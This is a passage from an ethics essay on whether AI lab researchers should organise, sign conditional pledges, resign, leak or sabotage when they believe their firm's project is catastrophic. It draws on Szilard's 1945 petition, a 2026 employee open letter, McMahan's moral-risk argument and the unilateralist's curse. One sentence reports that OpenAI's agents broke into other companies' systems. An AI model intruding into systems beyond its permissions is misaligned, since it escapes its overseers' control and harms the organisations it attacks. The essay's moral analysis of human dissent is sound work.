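Stephanie Collins, in *Group Duties* (2019), thinks that only a group with a way of making decisions can have a duty. The four strangers have no such procedure, so they have no duty as a group to launch the boat. But each has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. She calls these *collectivisation duties*. Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), thinks the strangers can hold a duty jointly before they organise, roughly when each can see that the situation calls for a joint rescue. Neither view permits any of them to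 sit and do nothing. If they all do, Collins would say that each has failed in his own duty, and Schwenkenbecher could add that they have failed in a duty they shared.

The 2,000 researchers are in a similar position, because no single body can decide for all of them. The researcher could find out which colleagues agree with her, contact people at the other three firms and help to form an association that can negotiate. This avoids both of Dietz's objections, because asking people whether they would stop is neither pointless nor disastrous, provided they haven't already made up their minds. She is obliged to do less if she would lose her visa by organising, and nothing if organising is plainly hopeless.

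In *So What's My Part?*, Schulz connects each person's share of a collective duty with distributive justice. A senior scientist whom colleagues trust and managers can't easily dismiss should probably do more than a new employee. The chief executives should do the most, since each can speak for a whole firm and invite the other three to talk. But competition law may restrict what they can agree to. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise AI companies on that problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

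### Pledges that bind only when enough people sign

Even a willing researcher may be afraid to go first. A conditional pledge removes much of that fear. She promises to resign if enough others make the same promise, and until then she is free to stay. The American states in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact have made this kind of pledge. They will give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors have joined.

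For the firm that would halt if 50 researchers resigned, a pledge that took effect at exactly 50 signatures would be risky, because some signers will back out. If each signer has an 80% chance of keeping her word, independently of the others, the chance of at least 50 resignations is only about one in three with 60 signers, but about 97% with 70. In the original four-firm example, the pledge should take effect only when enough people have signed at every firm.

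An employee can more easily justify refusing to resign alone than refusing to sign a pledge to resign if enough others sign. She can't say that her sacrifice would be pointless, because she makes none unless the others join her. She could still object that the threshold is too low, or that her managers might see the list, though a lawyer could keep the names sealed until enough people had signed.

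A pledge works best among people in an assurance game. Someone who secretly prefers to keep her job while the others resign has a reason to sign and then break her word. The organisers could ask signers to deposit resignation letters in advance, which would make it harder to back out unnoticed. Managers might still offer the most valuable signers a lot of money to stay, as Turner feared at Google.

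Firms can make conditional pledges too. One could announce that it will halt once inspectors confirm that the other three have halted. If a rival keeps going, the firm has given up almost nothing. The stubborn rivals Carlsmith describes are therefore a reason not to stop alone, but they give a firm little reason to withhold this pledge.

### Szilard's petition

In July 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to persuade the American government to study the atomic bomb, tried to organise his colleagues behind a petition to President Truman. His first draft asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at that stage of the war. The final, milder version, dated 17 July, asked him not to use them on Japan unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused those terms. Seventy scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed, including Szilard.

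Szilard doubted that scientists would influence events, but he argued in a letter to colleagues that they should put their moral opposition on record however small the chance. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes and rejected the excuse that protest would have been useless, even though protest was much riskier for Germans than for Americans.

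The petition had no visible effect on the decision. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, didn't allow it to circulate there. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held it until 1 August. Truman was in Europe and almost certainly never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Szilard did what Collins and Schwenkenbecher would ask of him. He found people who agreed, softened the petition so that more of them could sign, and addressed it to Truman, the one person who could decide. But the signers didn't say what they would do if Truman ignored them. A threat to stop work would probably have come too late, because the army had already tested a bomb and the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part.

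Szilard's problem was also simpler than the one at the four firms. He only had to persuade Truman, who did not need any rival's agreement to decide against bombing Japan.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the results could outpace people's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so the signers ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI development.

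The website lists 1,171 signatures, and the total had passed 1,200 within a day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of another AI company, wrote that he signed because the letter helps to establish common knowledge that co-ordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters in an assurance game, where a researcher who privately wants to slow down may carry on because she doesn't know that her rivals want the same. It matters much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a firm that knows its rivals want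 to stop may still want to race ahead of them.

The signatories asked for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This is less than many readers assumed. He thinks it let people sign even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is or when to act. Like Szilard, the organisers seem to have accepted a weaker text to get more signatures. The letter is also not a conditional pledge, because nobody promised to stop, resign or refuse anything. Many signatories probably risked little, since their own executives had signed or approved, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would make a sacrifice.

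Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably to the letter. Six weeks later, the executives jointly endorsed a slower pace, and at the end of September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The letter may have made these steps easier, but it is hard to say how much, because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems shortly before it appeared, and Coxon resigned just before the executives spoke.

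On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next major model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company was moving engineers to safety and security work, though smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic took a real step without waiting for a treaty. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race, and the company had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Amodei said only a law could make every company comply.

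Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by early December the United States had passed no new law to slow the companies down, and that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely. These staff knew from the letter that hundreds of colleagues and competitors shared some of their worries, but not how many would stop work if the others did, because the letter didn't cover that.

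## Who may judge that the project is catastrophic?

In the four-firm example, the researcher knows that the risk is 20%, but nobody at a real company knows the actual risk. Two colleagues can read the same test results, and one may put the risk at 20% and the other at 1%. If the more worried colleague is wrong, she may give up her career for nothing, or leak a document that makes everyone less safe.

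### What soldiers can be expected to know

The traditional excuse for soldiers who fight in unjust wars is that they couldn't have known better. They see few of the facts, trust their officers and believe that their country doesn't start unjust wars. In *Can Soldiers Be Expected to Know Whether Their War Is Just?*, McMahan accepts that ignorance often partly excuses them, but thinks it rarely excuses them fully.

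Whether a mistaken person has an excuse depends partly on the kind of mistake. A German soldier who had good reason to believe that Poland was about to attack would have had an excuse for fighting. One who knew that Poland was no threat, but thought Germans were entitled to Polish land, had little or no excuse.

A soldier's excuse also depends on how good his evidence was and how much was at stake. McMahan compares two cases in which a soldier believes, on equally decent evidence, that an unjust war is just. In one, the war is small and he will probably see no fighting. In the other, he will kill many people and help cause a catastrophe. His excuse is much weaker in the second case, because he needed better evidence before doing something so serious. Similarly, an afternoon's reading might be enough for a researcher whose product could at worst lose people's photographs, but not for one whose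 product could kill a million people.

McMahan doubts that most soldiers try to find out whether their war is just. There have been many unjust wars, but serving soldiers have seldom refused to fight in them, and he can't believe that nearly all of them thought carefully and got it wrong. He also dismisses the possibility that many knew the war was unjust but were too frightened to refuse. That seems hasty, because a soldier who expects prison has good reason to keep his doubts to himself. McMahan is more convincing when he argues that ignorance becomes a weaker excuse the more often it is used, because soldiers who know that others have pleaded ignorance also know that there is a question to investigate. Similarly, more than 1,200 AI workers have signed a public letter about the pace of their industry, so their colleagues can hardly say that the question never came up.

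### Why doubt favours refusing

Suppose a soldier is ordered to fight in a distant country. His own country is in no danger, experts dispute his government's claims, and he has little time to decide. Renzo would tell him to obey if he is unsure. McMahan's advice is to refuse if he is unsure, based on what McMahan calls the "argument from moral risk".

The soldier can make two mistakes. If he fights and the war is unjust, he kills innocent people. If he refuses and the war is just, he fails to protect innocent people, though his replacement will probably protect them. Most of us think killing is worse than failing to save, so if the two mistakes are equally likely, it is morally safer to refuse. If killing an innocent person is three times as bad as letting one die, and the same number of lives is at stake either way, he should refuse unless he is more than 75% sure that the war is just.

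McMahan warns against overstating this, because an unsure soldier doesn't set out to kill people he knows to be innocent, which would be worse. In Lazar's view, a killing is more wrong the more likely it is that the victim is not liable to be killed. A soldier who thinks there is an even chance that his enemies are innocent would then wrong them less than one who is nearly certain they are, but more than one with good reason to think his war is just.

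One objection is that soldiers who followed this advice would also refuse to fight in just wars. Vitoria thought they might hand their country over to the enemy, which would be much worse than fighting despite their doubts. The argument also leads towards *contingent pacifism*, the view that a war could be justified in principle but hardly any real war is.

McMahan replies that people can often become confident that a war is just, as they could about the Allied war against Nazi Germany. Soldiers also have few doubts when someone invades their country. He thinks it would be hard to find a just war of defence that a country lost because too many of its soldiers refused to fight for reasons of conscience. It may well be safer for a Swiss soldier to obey, because Switzerland has a long record of neutrality.

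Bazargan (2014) argues in *Varieties of Contingent Pacifism in War* that governments so often mistake unjust wars for just ones, and unjust wars do so much damage, that we should adopt a strong presumption against war even if it sometimes prevents a just one. The presumption should be stronger for a government with a history of mistakes or deception. By the same reasoning, a firm that has hidden bad test results deserves less benefit of the doubt than one that publishes them. But a firm's record of small accidents may be poor evidence about a disaster that has never happened.

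### When staying out may raise the danger

The argument from moral risk is strongest when refusing leaves people no worse off. McMahan concedes that it has less force in a defensive war, where refusing may leave people exposed to attack. Firms claim to be in a similar position when they say they are racing to keep a reckless rival from winning.

The argument is also weaker for someone whose work reduces the danger. On the earlier figures, a safety researcher who stays saves 100 lives in expectation, but if her presence also helps the firm avoid regulation, staying leads to 100 more deaths in expectation. Wrongly leaving is therefore as bad as wrongly staying, and the same people bear both risks, so doubt alone is no reason for her to leave, and she has to rely on her best estimate of whether staying would save lives.

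A colleague who only makes the system more powerful is in a different position, because he helps to endanger people if he wrongly carries on, whereas if he wrongly refuses, they may wait longer for a useful product. If he is unsure whether the project is catastrophic, that is a reason to stop, unless he has good evidence that his firm is safer than its rivals.

### The unilateralist's curse

A single researcher who wrongly judges a project to be catastrophic does little damage by resigning but can do a great deal by leaking. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which several people who all want the common good can each take a step that affects everyone. Some overestimate the value of the step and others underestimate it, so a harmful step will be taken if even one person overestimates it enough.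 This becomes more likely as the number of people who could take the step grows. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a few rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A published secret is also very hard to take back. The curse is less severe when people can undo the step.

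If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging that a harmful step would do good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that leaking a certain document would do more harm than good, and that each of a firm's 500 researchers independently has a 1% chance of thinking otherwise and leaking it. Although each researcher is very reliable, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%.

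Now suppose the researchers are divided into 250 fixed pairs, and nobody leaks unless her partner independently agrees. The chance that both members of a pair are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 250 pairs is 1 − 0.9999^250, or about 2.5%.

Fixing the partner matters. Most people look for a second opinion by asking colleagues until one agrees. If a researcher can do that, the leak will happen whenever any two of the 500 are wrong, and the chance of that is 96%.

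Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They could share their evidence, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even letting only the tallest person decide would help, because there would be one chance of a mistake instead of 500.

They could also discount their own estimates, as sensible bidders do at an auction, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Suppose a leak is as likely to be good as bad, and each person judges correctly 70% of the time. A researcher who thinks it would be good can be 70% confident. If three equally reliable colleagues then independently tell her it would be a mistake, her confidence should fall to about 16%.

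### Shared mistakes

These figures are correct only if people make their mistakes independently. But colleagues read the same documents and talk to each other, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a misleading memo goes round the firm. If it does, each researcher has a 20% chance of believing it and favouring the harmful leak, and if it doesn't, nobody favours the leak. Each researcher still has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the results are very different.

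| Before leaking, a researcher needs | Chance of a harmful leak, independent mistakes | Chance of a harmful leak, misleading memo |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's agreement | 99.3% | 5% |
| Her fixed partner's agreement | 2.5% | 5% |
| Any one colleague's agreement | 96% | 5% |

The unilateralist's curse is much weaker when people's mistakes have a shared source, such as a misleading memo, because the mistakes then happen together and usually don't happen at all. But a shared source also makes it useless to require a partner's agreement before acting, since once the memo circulates, there will almost certainly be two people who both believe it.

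So the researcher should consult someone who relies on different evidence. She should also check whether the colleagues who disagree with her formed their views independently. If all three simply repeat what their team leader told them, they count as one opinion, and her confidence should fall only to 50%. A reader of the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a similar point about people who all follow the same guru, and suggests the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People would form their own views without trying to agree, so that any agreement would count as evidence, and would consult each other before doing anything drastic.

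### When everyone wrongly keeps quiet

The principle of conformity can also stop people from doing good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it isn't clear the world would have been better if everyone had always followed it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than the ones who failed.

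They also suggest that a vote could include outsiders. Outsiders can't vote on a document they haven't read, but an insider can imagine how they would vote if they had read it, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. The million people at risk from the four firms would probably vote to release a safety report, but they might well vote against releasing it if it also explained how to build the system.

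The forum post argues that people are already too reluctant to act alone. Employers punish dissent, friends expect loyalty, and most of us tend to go along with the group. A principle of conformity would make people more reluctant still. This objection is good in a firm where everyone is afraid to dissent, but weaker where many people would like to be the one who saves the world.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse matters less when other people can catch a mistake later. A chemist with a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for further testing even if a computer predicts side effects, because later tests are meant to find them. The curse matters most for rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong says future AI belongs in all three groups. The curse applies to companies at least as much as to leakers.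 If several firms could release a dangerous system, the first to do so will probably be one that underestimates the danger. So an executive who has gone ahead on his own judgement is in a weak position to tell a researcher not to trust hers.

If people were unafraid and judged independently, a good leak would almost always happen, because all 500 researchers would have to miss the case for it to fail. But suppose fear leaves each researcher with only a 5% chance of both recognising a good leak and daring to make it. If they can act alone, someone almost certainly will. If each needs a fixed partner who must also recognise it and dare, the chance of a leak falls to about 47%.

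To compare the two mistakes, suppose that a good leak saves 2,500 lives in expectation and that a leak is equally likely to be good or bad. Each researcher still has a 1% chance of making a bad leak.

| Rule | A bad leak costs 500 lives | A bad leak costs 5,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may leak alone | about 1,000 saved | about 1,230 lost |
| A fixed partner must agree | about 575 saved | about 520 saved |

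If a bad leak causes 500 deaths, letting people act alone is better, even though it makes a bad leak almost certain. If a bad leak causes 5,000 deaths, as it would on average with a 10% chance of making rivals hurry, the partner rule is much better.

Making people less afraid would be better still. If each researcher had a 20% chance of recognising a good leak and daring to make it, almost every good leak would happen even under the partner rule. Legal protection for whistleblowers therefore makes caution less harmful, because people can wait for a second opinion without staying silent for ever.

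### Salary, shares and friends

McMahan mentions a steady income among the reasons people join the army. Once in, they feel loyal to their comrades, and their training discourages them from thinking critically about orders. A researcher gets no such training, but she may hold shares that will be worth $2 million if her firm succeeds. If she decided that its project was catastrophic, she would also have to admit that she had spent years on something harmful, and she might lose her friends. All of this gives her reasons to hope that the project is safe, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous the project is.

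We should still take employees' judgments into account. Suppose an impartial expert has a 70% chance of calling a dangerous project dangerous, and a 30% chance of saying the same about a safe one. An employee with shares is less likely to raise the alarm, so her chances are 40% and 10%. If the project was as likely to be dangerous as safe before anyone spoke, it is 70% likely to be dangerous after a warning from the expert, and 80% likely after one from the employee. If the employee says it is safe, there is still a 40% chance that it is dangerous, compared with 30% if the expert says so.

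For the same reason, McMahan thinks soldiers should trust their doubts about a war more than their confidence in it. Likewise, if three colleagues oppose a leak and all three would lose money from it, the researcher should give their opinions less weight.

This doesn't support every drastic choice. Resigning costs her a salary, so she has probably thought hard about it. She may lose nothing by leaking anonymously, and someone whose managers refused her a promotion might enjoy the firm's embarrassment. Loyalty can also bias her against the project. If her closest friends all think that AI will kill everyone, and admire people who quit, their agreement is about as independent as that of her managers.

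An employee who owns shares in her firm could write down what test results would convince her that a rival should stop, before she looks at her own firm's results. If her firm's system then produces those results and she finds reasons why they don't count, owning the shares may be influencing her judgment.

### How sure she has to be

A researcher who refuses to work on the system needs the least confidence. If she is wrong, she bears most of the cost herself, the firm can hire someone else, and she can usually go back to similar work. There is hardly any curse, because one mistaken resignation settles nothing. Even at a firm that would halt if 50 of its 500 researchers resigned, independent 1% errors would practically never be enough to halt it. On the weights used for the soldier, a well-founded 25% chance that her work is gravely wrong would be enough. (This is different from the chance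 of a disaster, since it may be gravely wrong to impose even a small risk.)

Reporting a concern to a regulator doesn't require much more, because an official can check the report and drop it if it is mistaken.

A public leak is very hard to undo, and it harms other people if it goes wrong. On the figures in the last table, a good leak saves 2,500 lives. If a bad leak causes 500 deaths, one person's leak does good on average when the chance that it is a good one is more than 500 ÷ (500 + 2,500), or 17%. If a bad leak causes 5,000 deaths, that chance must be more than 67%. A person deciding whether to leak should set a higher threshold if causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, and she should estimate her chance of being right only after allowing for her colleagues' disagreement.

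She also has to be right about more things. She might be 80% sure that the project is gravely dangerous and, if it is, 70% sure that a leak would help. Then she is only 56% sure that the leak is a good idea. That is enough to justify leaking if a mistake would kill 500 people, but not if it would kill 5,000.

A saboteur needs to be surer still, because she must also be right that no open method would work and that the damage won't hurt anyone. If she is 80% sure of the danger, 70% sure of the benefit, and 80% sure of each of these two further claims in turn, she is only about 36% sure that all four are true. In the original four-firm example, even complete certainty about the 20% risk wouldn't justify sabotage, because sabotaging one firm saves nobody.

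Her mistake may also badly hurt a small number of people. Bazargan finds it plausible that someone who imposes a 50% chance of death on an innocent person must prevent more than ten times as much harm as someone who imposes a 5% chance. If so, a saboteur who puts a cleaner in serious danger needs a much stronger case than a leaker who very slightly raises the risk for everyone.

A leaker can show her evidence to a lawyer or an independent expert before she acts. A saboteur who asks for a second opinion risks being reported or drawing someone else into a conspiracy, so she will probably act without one, even though it is the check she needs most.
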